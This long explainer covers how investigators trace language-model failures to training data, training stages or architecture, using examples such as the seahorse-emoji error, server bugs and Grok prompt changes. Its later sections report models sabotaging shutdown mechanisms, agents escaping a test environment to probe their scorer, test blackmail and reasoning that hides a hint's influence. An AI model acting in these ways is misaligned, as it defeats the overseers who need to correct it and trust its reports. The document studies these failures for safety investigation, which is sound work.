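# Root-cause analysis of language-model failures: tracing them to training or architecture

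## What is the root cause of a model's failure?

Root-cause analysis of a language model is the search for what in the model's training or design makes it fail. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose a network design and training material, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the continuations are good enough. So when a model fails, meaning that it reproducibly does something its developers neither intended nor want, there is no faulty line of code to find. Red-teamers, the people and automated systems that search models for failures from inside or outside the developer's organisation, can prove that a failure exists by reproducing it, but finding its cause takes other methods and often other permissions.

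In 2025, users noticed a harmless failure in several chatbots, which insist that there is a seahorse emoji when none exists. When a user asks for it, ChatGPT prints some other emoji, corrects itself and tries again, a pattern Futurism called stammering. What causes this?

Some failures come from the prompt. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites the chatbot Grok, which drifted into conspiracy talk about South Africa after somebody sabotaged its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. The prompt explains little about the seahorse failure, since *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post, reports that the neutral question in its title is enough to trigger it in ChatGPT. Theia Vogel, whose analysis *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes, suggests that many people in the training data may believe the emoji exists, or that the model may generalise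 from all the other sea animals that do have one. Brian Huang, whom *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes, describes an internal mechanism in which the network builds a vector that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji", but its last layer has no matching symbol to print. The architecture can also be blamed, because it makes the network pick from a fixed list of symbols at every step, even when the list lacks the one it needs.

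Most of these answers are compatible. Training set the weights, the weights build the vector, and the fixed list turns the vector into a wrong emoji. Vogel's two suggestions are rivals, because they lead to different predictions for a model trained without the writing of people who hold the belief. Such a model should not have the belief if the original model learned it from those people, but it should still fail if the original model generalised from the dolphin and crab emoji.

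Knowing the root cause matters more when an agent, a model that acts through software tools, does something destructive than when a model fails on an emoji. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a simple filter on destructive actions should suffice if the model was confused, but a model that subverts its instructions on purpose would work around the filter.

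### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, on the bulk of the available text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The procedure lowers a loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In CSET's example, a network that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the" incurs a high loss, and the update makes "the" less likely and "be" more likely. Pretraining leaves a network that predicts text well but is poor at refusing harmful requests. It also leaves tendencies that persist wherever later training gives no guidance, the pretraining prior.

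Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It applies the same loss to example responses of the kind the developer wants. Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second model to these judgements and use its scores as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without this second model. In general, reinforcement learning samples responses, called rollouts, from the model being trained, scores each with a reward, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

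A training signal is anything that changes the weights at any stage of training, such as an example text, a preference label or a reward. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Post-training, which is everything after pretraining, can also cause failures. CSET attributes ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 to changes in post-training, and GPT models' strange tendency to mention goblins a year later to two post-training processes that compounded each other.

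### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. That list starts off the token's residual stream, a running vector $h$ to which every layer adds something. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text: it gives each position it can see a weight, and the weights add up to one. The MLP, a small network of its own, then processes each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

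$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

After the last layer, the network compares $h$ with an output vector $u_a$ for every token $a$ in its vocabulary. The comparison yields a score, the logit $\ell(a) = u_a \cdot h$, and the logits become probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(b)}}.$$

A sampling rule picks a token, the token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the rule has to pick some token even when none fits. This is Huang's account of the seahorse, expressed in symbols. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text.

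### A cause as a difference between training runs

A root cause of a model's failure is a factor in its training or design that, if changed while everything else stayed the same, would remove or reduce the failure. A user's prompt is therefore a trigger, and the root cause is whatever made the model respond to it as it does. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the existing model with one that someone would have to train.

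For training data the comparison has a formula. Let $D$ be all the training data, $S$ a subset under suspicion, and $B$ a score for the behaviour, say the share of test prompts on which the model fails. The removal effect, as Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define it, is

$$\tau_B(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[B(\theta_{D,\xi}) - B(\theta_{D\setminus S,\xi})\big].$$

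Here $\theta_{D,\xi}$ is the model trained on $D$ with random seed $\xi$, $D\setminus S$ is the data without $S$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$ is the average over seeds. If models trained with the suspect texts fail on 90% of prompts and models trained without them fail on 30%, the removal effect is 0.6. The same subtraction gives the effect of a reward or a design choice, using models trained with and without it.

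Bouadi and colleagues could measure this directly because they used a small model that makes predictions from tables and 5,000 synthetic training tasks. They ranked the tasks by estimated influence on the model's accuracy across 22 real datasets, removed the top 5%, and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates to keep the amount of training constant. The accuracy score (ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell by 0.013. Removing random tasks instead lowered it by 0.002, give or take 0.004. They stress that the result holds for one learning procedure and is not a fixed property of the tasks.

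We average over seeds because training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the initial weights and the order of the data as random variables, so a dataset determines a distribution of models. Removing a set of examples might change how much the failure rate varies from run to run without changing its mean, and an average would miss this. *MAGIC* (2025) instead predicts how removing training data would affect one particular model. For a 2-billion-parameter model, its predictions for removing random 1% subsets of the instruction-tuning data correlated at 0.97 with the test losses of models retrained without those subsets. Someone investigating an incident wants to know about the model that caused it, while a developer about to train a successor cares more about the average.

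Directly measuring how removing a training example affects a model takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, it trained the model once on the full dataset and 50 times with one example left out.

A failure may also have no single cause. To return to the seahorse example with invented numbers, suppose models trained on all the data fail on 80% of prompts. Removing only the texts by people who misremember the emoji, or only the lists of other sea-animal emojis, leaves the rate at 80%, but removing both lowers it to 5%. Each set alone then has a removal effect of zero, and the two together have one of 0.75. An investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Now suppose the failure needs both sets, so that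 removing either lowers the rate to 5%. Each has a removal effect of 0.75, and the effects add up to twice the effect of removing both, so we can't use them to divide the blame into shares. The cause may also be spread across many texts. If ten thousand texts each add a thousandth of a percentage point to the failure rate, they add ten points together, but the effect of any one text would be too small to distinguish from the noise between seeds.

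There is evidence that this kind of redundancy occurs in practice. Bouadi and colleagues note that synthetic tasks can substitute for one another, so two runs may learn the same behaviour from different examples. They found that attributions to kinds of task were somewhat more stable than attributions to single tasks. It often makes more sense to ask which kind of data produced a behaviour than which document did.

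### Four grades of evidence

Most claims about causes rest on weaker evidence, because few investigators have the resources for the direct measurement. The weakest kind is co-occurrence, where the suspected factor and the failure appear together. Vogel's observation that many people believe in the emoji is evidence of this kind. So is the fact that GPT-5 and Claude, which come from different companies, share the failure. That makes one company's private reward an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out anything the companies have in common, from web text to the transformer.

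Co-occurrence can mislead even when it looks specific, because a training example can resemble a failure without having done much to produce it. Bouadi and colleagues tested several methods for tracing a behaviour to training tasks. For a behaviour that involved misleading shortcuts, TracIn was better than influence functions at finding tasks with planted shortcuts, which appeared among its top 5% at 1.81 times their base rate, against 1.60 for influence functions. Yet removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest did more damage, beating random removal by 0.030 against TracIn's 0.023. A method that chose the tasks most similar to the behaviour did slightly worse than chance. The gaps are small and the random controls few, so the order of the methods could change.

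Localisation is the next grade, and it finds where in the network the failure takes shape. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gives a standard recipe. Take the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measure how far the network prefers the true answer to a false one, as a difference of logits:

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{Virginia}) - \ell(\text{Milan}).$$

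To test a single component, researchers corrupt the input so that the preference shrinks, then restore that component's clean activations. If $\Delta$ recovers, the component carries the information.

An intervention on the finished model goes further by changing the component to see whether the failure goes away. Removing or neutralising a part in this way is called ablation. The line between this grade and localisation is not sharp. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts causal tracing and ablation on the same rung of the "ladder" that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to separate association, intervention and counterfactuals. The distinction is still useful in practice, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer does not show which layer to edit. It suggested that an edit in one layer can override what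 another layer holds. An edit can therefore stop a failure without touching its source. Even a perfect ablation explains only how the finished network fails, not which training signal built the part responsible.

Only confirmatory retraining can settle whether a suspected cause is the root cause of a failure. The investigator retrains the model, changing only the suspected cause, and compares the result with a control run. The difference between the two runs is the removal effect, up to sampling error.

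### What each kind of access permits

An investigator's access limits how strong the available evidence can be, but the usual terms for levels of access are inconsistent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count the training data as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends white-box access only to activations, weights and architecture, and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives a grey-box evaluator some view of the model's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun's grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but no view of the internals. Because a "white-box audit" may or may not be able to test a training cause, it is safer to list what the investigator actually has.

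| The investigator has | Possible work | Best evidence about the root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Vary the prompt, count failures, compare public models | Co-occurrence |
| Weights | Trace, ablate and edit components; fine-tune copies | Localisation and intervention on the finished model |
| Checkpoints as well | Find when the failure appeared | The same, with a shorter list of suspects |
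| Training data as well | Search the data, estimate each example's influence | The same, with named suspects in the data |
| The training pipeline and a budget to retrain | Change one factor and train again | Confirmatory retraining |

Queries allow more than the first row suggests, because changing a prompt is an experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of model behaviour in this way. Each measured rate in its evaluation data is based on 30 responses, which is enough to detect large effects, though the standard error is still about nine percentage points for rates near one half. But these experiments identify only what triggers a failure, not its root cause. Fine-tuning a copy of the weights has a similar limit. It can show that a certain kind of data can produce the failure, but not whether that data did so in the original model.

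Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the gap with a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs, its prompts and the documents the assistant retrieves. A regulator sees only the outputs, and the provider may update the model without notice before the regulator can reproduce the behaviour. Only the provider can test whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data.

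More queries can make up for less access on some questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to carry out simulated audits and found that data and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating a classifier's bias. For catching lies in four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, and deeper access added little. However, these audits test *whether* a model has a property, not why. Queries cannot substitute for changing the training data, so an outside red-teamer with only query access can document a failure, map its triggers and propose a cause, but cannot establish the cause.

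*Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to models as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. These limits became a pressing problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved in such an incident and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it also calls for experiments that remove parts of the training data. OpenAI granted much less access. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at the company's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact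 non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not run even the prompt experiments that any customer can run on a public model.

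## Is the model at fault, and when in training did the failure appear?

Prompt experiments come early in an investigation because they take little effort and can save a lot of work. The output a user sees depends on more than the model's weights. A system prompt may precede the conversation, a search tool may add documents, a filter may alter the answer, and many servers run copies of the network. If the fault lies in one of these, a search through the training data will find nothing or, worse, a plausible but wrong explanation.

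### From a complaint to a minimal pair

The investigator starts by reproducing the failure. That takes a record of everything behind the bad response: the whole prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and whatever the tools returned. Sampling is random, so a single repeat settles little, and the investigator needs a rate. If the model fails on $k$ of $n$ samples, the estimated rate is $\hat p = k/n$, with a standard error of

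$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Twenty failures in 100 samples give an estimated failure rate of 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points. If $n$ samples contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence, so 1,000 samples without a failure are compatible with a rate of three per thousand. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would fail 3,000 times daily.

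The investigator then shortens the prompt as far as possible while the failure still occurs, and changes the remaining elements one at a time. The aim is to find a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ in a single element, where only one produces the failure. For "Is there a seahorse emoji?", a good second prompt asks about something that has no emoji and that nobody believes has one. If the model correctly says no, a missing emoji is not enough to cause the failure, and the false belief matters. Asking about a dolphin would be a weaker test because it changes two things at once: the dolphin emoji exists, and people who remember it are not misremembering.

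With enough variants, some will look different by chance. Among 40 changes that have no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold will flag about two, so the investigator should repeat any promising pair on fresh samples. Redundancy can also hide a cause, as it can with training data. If either of two sentences in the prompt is enough to trigger the failure, deleting them one at a time won't stop it, and both will wrongly seem irrelevant.

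A minimal pair identifies a trigger, but not whether the trigger acts on the weights or on something around them. To find out, the investigator holds the prompt fixed and varies the rest. Let $F(\theta, s)$ be the failure rate of weights $\theta$ inside a surrounding system $s$, which covers the hidden instructions, the tools and the servers. Two comparisons matter:

$$F(\theta, s_1) - F(\theta, s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(\theta_1, s) - F(\theta_0, s).$$

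One test keeps the weights fixed and changes the system around them, while another changes the weights and keeps the system fixed. For the first, the developer runs the suspect weights in a plain reference setup without a system prompt, filters or tools. If the failure persists, the weights are enough to produce it. If it disappears, the developer adds the missing parts back until the failure returns.

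### Three faults in the servers

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The complaints could have reflected ordinary variation in feedback, a change to the model's weights, a deliberate cut in quality to save money at busy hours, or a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

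The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From August 5 it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 in how the company distributed its traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there, so some customers had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service, which offers the same model, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests.

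The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not fit the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

The third bug took longer to understand. Claude picks its next token from a shortlist of the most probable ones, and on TPUs different steps of this calculation ran at different numerical precision. In the 16-bit format Anthropic uses, probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008 round to the same number, while a 32-bit format keeps them distinct. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the token that was actually most probable could drop off the shortlist. Engineers had patched a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the patch, thinking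 it was no longer needed. The patch had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Whether this bug appeared depended on factors unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so comparing minimal pairs of prompts would not have found the bug. The engineers instead wrote a short program that called the faulty operation directly. The operation gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Because the test didn't use a language model, it rules out the weights as the source of the error.

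The evidence for the third bug is weaker for some models. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, and undid the change on Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive search, but undid the change there as a precaution. If Sonnet 4's answers improved afterwards, fixing the other two bugs would explain the improvement just as well.

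Anthropic's own evaluations had missed these failures, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about four questions in a 500-question test would have gone to the wrong servers if the test ran through the public service, and it may not have used that service. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which they needed to start reproducing the failures.

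### Instructions that the user does not see

An instruction in a system prompt is easier to find than a compiler bug if outsiders can read the prompt. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Because they could see the instruction, nobody had to speculate about training. According to Fortune (2025), xAI leaves its prompts open for review and reverted the change once users pointed it out.

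A more serious failure came in July 2025, when Grok's account on X posted antisemitic and extremist content. Musk wrote on July 9 that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users had exploited a weakness in the model. xAI later blamed a July 7 update that mixed outdated instructions into the bot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, and that xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. The company also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement that Wccftech reproduces.

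The timing supports xAI's explanation. Updating the code around a model doesn't change its weights, so a sudden change in behaviour on the day of the update points to the instructions. xAI also named specific lines in them. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists one that told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, and another about understanding tone and context. According to xAI, the update made the bot draw on users' existing posts even when those were extremist. Blaming a single line would require measuring the failure rate with that line removed and the others in place.

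"Independent of the underlying language model" goes too far, though. The before-and-after comparison shows that changing the instructions changed this model's behaviour, but not that every model would have behaved the same way under them. A model with more training against extremist content might have stayed blunt without becoming hateful. Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, because the instructions triggered the failure and a trained readiness to follow them may have made it possible. Giving the outdated instructions to several models, or to several checkpoints of Grok, would show how much the weights contributed.

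### Shutdown resistance

The cause of a failure is harder to identify when the prompt contains no obvious mistake. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. They may have had a drive for self-preservation, or they may simply have prioritised solving the maths problems.

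Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the situation with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version about 1,000 times. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which let the shutdown happen. They counted anything else as a failure, including a brief look around the file system.

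| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice partway through, no advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| No conflict: the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The last two rows bear most directly on self-preservation. A model that resists shutdown for its own sake should resist more when it faces a wipe, and should still resist once the maths is done. Gemini did neither. With the clarified instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs, and both complied fully when there was no conflict. The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in this environment, but allow that a mild preference for survival could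 still exist.

The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% did more than clarify which instruction ranks higher. It also told the model to keep asking for problems, because the researchers had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently taking this to be the right way to accept a shutdown, and their strict measure counted this as resistance. Some of the 16-point gain may come from this second change. The replacement test raised the stakes only under the clear instructions, where compliance was already complete and a weak preference for survival would have been hard to see. Raising them under the 84% wording would have been more sensitive, because a weak preference could have changed the outcome of some runs.

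In follow-up work, Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Both groups found that wording has a large effect, but the 100% result came from one particular wording, and the researchers say resistance could return in a modified environment.

A commenter under the post objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the model does reason that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but gives more weight to an explicit order. That is the kind of reasoning that worries safety researchers. Another commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the current task differs from having learned in training to preserve oneself whatever the task. The experiment provides evidence about this general self-preservation but doesn't rule out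 shutdown avoidance driven by the task. It also doesn't show which training signal made Gemini put a maths exercise ahead of a shutdown notice in 93% of the original runs.

### What a model's stated reasoning can show

Google DeepMind's researchers got their hypothesis by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the text that many current models write before they answer. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, doing so in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. The researchers then changed the instructions to test whether the stated reason mattered. This test was needed because a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

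The usual way to check them is itself a minimal pair. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes it, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours some other answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. In these cases the hint presumably changed the answer, so one can check whether the written reasoning admits it:

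$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

A low rate means that a model's reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer, though the measure has flaws. Some switches happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of questions when asked twice, and spreads those changes evenly over three alternatives. It will then switch to the hinted answer on 3% of questions by chance, and in those cases its reasoning has no influence from the hint to report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. The measure can also err in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it.

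An investigator who reads only a model's answers can miss evidence in the reasoning it writes beforehand. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint it had been given in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These numbers are rough because they come from keyword matching, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact. It is also hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Two automatic classifiers in the same work put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%, and they differed by 43 points on hints that invited flattery.

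Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied mostly on the agents' stated reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their independent review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had AI readers go through the transcripts of 100 of the participants, all of whom had joined in the busiest hour, and label the one or more reasons each gave. The readers found information about the scorer, or access to it, among the reasons in 97 transcripts, and solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

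The count of 97 against 89 hardly separates the two motives, so the conclusion relies on the forced choice, and Wijk and colleagues say the two were often hard to tell apart. They had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. But the researchers also say that many agents were already very confident their task was impossible, and an agent that believes this has little use for a solution. This observation fits the scorer motive and doesn't depend on the labels.

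Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't identify a cause in training. An interest in the scorer could come from a reward for passing scores regardless of how the model got them, from examples that the model imitated, or from a lack of training on unsolvable tasks. Each of these would produce similar sentences in a transcript, but each needs a different fix. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher said the agents had been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but the review team could not test this. It also could not test the stated motive, for example by giving the model solvable tasks, because it had no access to the main model.

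### Finding the stage

Once the failure is clearly in the weights, the investigator can look for when it appeared. If the developer has kept checkpoints, the investigator can run the same test on each one and see where the failure rate changes. The first checkpoints to test are those from the end of pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2, an open model, investigators traced one change in behaviour to the step between SFT and DPO.

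A training stage may have hundreds of checkpoints, and testing each one thoroughly takes a lot of compute. If the failure is absent at the start of the stage and present at the end, investigators can test the midpoint instead. If the failure is present there, it appeared in the first half, otherwise in the second, and they repeat the process on that half. Ten such steps narrow 1,000 checkpoints down to two neighbouring ones. Programmers use the same search to find which edit broke a program.

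A model's failure rate drifts and every measurement of it is noisy, whereas software usually either works or breaks. Testing 300 samples per checkpoint is comfortably enough to tell a 2% rate from a 10% rate, because the difference is then about four standard errors. But if each comparison has a 1% chance of error, ten comparisons have nearly a 10% chance of including at least one, and a single error sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. The failure may also appear, vanish and return, in which case halving finds one of its appearances, not necessarily the first. It is safer to test a coarse grid of checkpoints across the whole stage before halving, and to retest the final two neighbouring checkpoints with many more samples.

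The test also has to mean the same thing at every checkpoint. A pretrained network has not learned to answer as an assistant, so it may continue a question with more questions. Its failure rate of zero would say nothing about what it would do if it did answer. One remedy is to put a few sample exchanges in front of the question, and another is to skip sampling and compare the probabilities of two fixed responses, a failing one $y^-$ and a normal one $y^+$:

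$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The margin $m$ can shift toward failure long before the failure shows up in samples. If a model can give only these two responses, its failure rate is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose $m$ is −8 after pretraining, −3 after SFT and +1 after preference training. The failure rate then goes from 0.03% to 5% to 73%. SFT accounts for five of the nine units the margin moved, but preference training added 68 of the 73 percentage points, so someone looking only at the rates would blame preference training.

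The example shows that one training stage can set up a failure that appears in a later stage. Neither scale is the right one for dividing blame between them. If SFT had left the margin at −8, the same four-unit push from preference training would have produced a failure rate of about 2%. To check this in a real model, the developer would have to repeat the later stage from a differently prepared starting point, because the push may depend on where training starts.

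Reinforcement learning depends on earlier stages even more directly, since it can only reward responses that the model already produces. If a way of cheating has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 rollouts will contain it 0.1 times on average, and most training runs will never reward it. If earlier training has raised the probability to one in a thousand, the same number of rollouts will contain it about 100 times, and a careless reward can then reinforce it. The failure would first become visible during reinforcement learning, and the reward would be a real cause, but removing the earlier data might also have prevented it.

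Pretraining can also contribute to a failure, because later training may leave parts of the pretraining prior untouched. This is one explanation for the blackmail that Claude 4 models committed in tests. Attributing either that blackmail or the goblins in GPT models to a single training stage would be misleading.

All this requires checkpoints from during training, which outsiders rarely have. Companies tend to release only the final weights, sometimes with the pretrained network. A developer that has kept both the checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data can list the examples or rollouts used between any two checkpoints. Without that record, the search can show when the failure appeared but not which data might have caused it. Even with the record, most of the listed data will have nothing to do with the failure.

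### Comparing two checkpoints from the inside

Behavioural tests find only the changes that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing compares the internals of two checkpoints and looks for what is different. The simplest version runs both on the same texts and averages the difference in their activations at some layer,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_B(x_i) - h_A(x_i)\big),$$

where $A$ is the earlier checkpoint and $B$ the later one. The subtraction makes sense because $B$ started out as a copy of $A$, so the numbers in the two lists still have roughly the same meaning. Two networks trained separately would not line up in this way. The result is a single direction, however, and training changes many things at once.

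A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of features, each of them ideally one recognisable concept, and uses the same features to describe both checkpoints. For each text it computes how strongly every feature is active, $f_j \ge 0$, from the two sets of activations together. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from its own version of the dictionary:

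$$\hat h_A = b_A + \sum_j f_j\, v_j^A, \qquad \hat h_B = b_B + \sum_j f_j\, v_j^B.$$

Training minimises the error of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps most features switched off for any given text:

$$\lVert h_A - \hat h_A\rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat h_B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert v_j^A\rVert + \lVert v_j^B\rVert\big).$$

The lengths of the two vectors show which checkpoints use a feature. If $v_j^A$ and $v_j^B$ are about equally long, both checkpoints use it. If $v_j^A$ is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in $B$. The investigator reads the texts on which the new features are most active and looks for a feature that fits the failure.

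The penalty can make an old feature look new, which is an awkward flaw in a method for finding out when something appeared. Take a single feature that contributes an amount $C$ to a checkpoint's activations on some text, and let $c$ be the amount that the crosscoder assigns to it. It minimises $(C-c)^2 + \lambda c$, and the solution is

$$c = \max\!\big(0,\; C - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that contributes 1 in the later checkpoint and 0.15 in the earlier one gets 0.8 in the later checkpoint and exactly zero in the earlier one. The feature would look new in the later stage, although the earlier checkpoint already had it at 15% of its later strength. So before calling a feature new, the investigator should look for it directly in the earlier checkpoint, for instance by training a simple classifier to detect the concept from that checkpoint's activations.

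Model diffing requires the weights of both checkpoints, enough computing power to train the crosscoder, and a large collection of texts. The collection has to include some texts on which the model fails, because the crosscoder can't learn a feature that is never active in it. Finding a new feature that is active during the failure shows only a correlation. To test whether the feature causes the finished model to fail, the investigator has to remove it or copy activations from one checkpoint into the other, which is a form of activation patching.

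## Which training examples taught the behaviour?

Even when the stage at which a failure appeared is known, many training examples could be responsible. For OLMo 2, the open model whose behaviour changed between SFT and DPO, the DPO stage alone used 378,341 preference pairs. Retraining without each pair in turn is infeasible, so training-data attribution estimates the effect of removing each one. It scores each example by how much it contributed to the behaviour, and the investigator inspects the highest-scoring examples.

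### The influence function

The classic estimate starts from weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Taking out one example $z$ leaves the objective $L-\frac1n\ell_z$, which has its minimum at some other point $\theta'$. The gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta') - \tfrac1n\nabla \ell_z(\theta') = 0.$$

If $\theta'$ is close to $\theta^*$, then $\nabla L(\theta')\approx H(\theta'-\theta^*)$, since $\nabla L(\theta^*)=0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Using the gradient of $\ell_z$ at $\theta^*$ as well and solving for the shift gives

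$$\theta'-\theta^* \approx \tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z .$$

A small shift in the weights changes the behaviour score $B$ by $\nabla B$ times the shift. The removal effect is the score with the example minus the score without it, so the sign flips:

$$\hat\tau_B(z) = -\tfrac1n\,\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z .$$

This is the influence function. Training on $z$ pushes the weights along $-\nabla\ell_z$, the inverse Hessian enlarges the push in directions where the loss on the other examples has little curvature, and $\nabla B$ converts the resulting change in weights into a change in behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign, because it measures the effect of removing an example, and drops the constant $\frac1n$.

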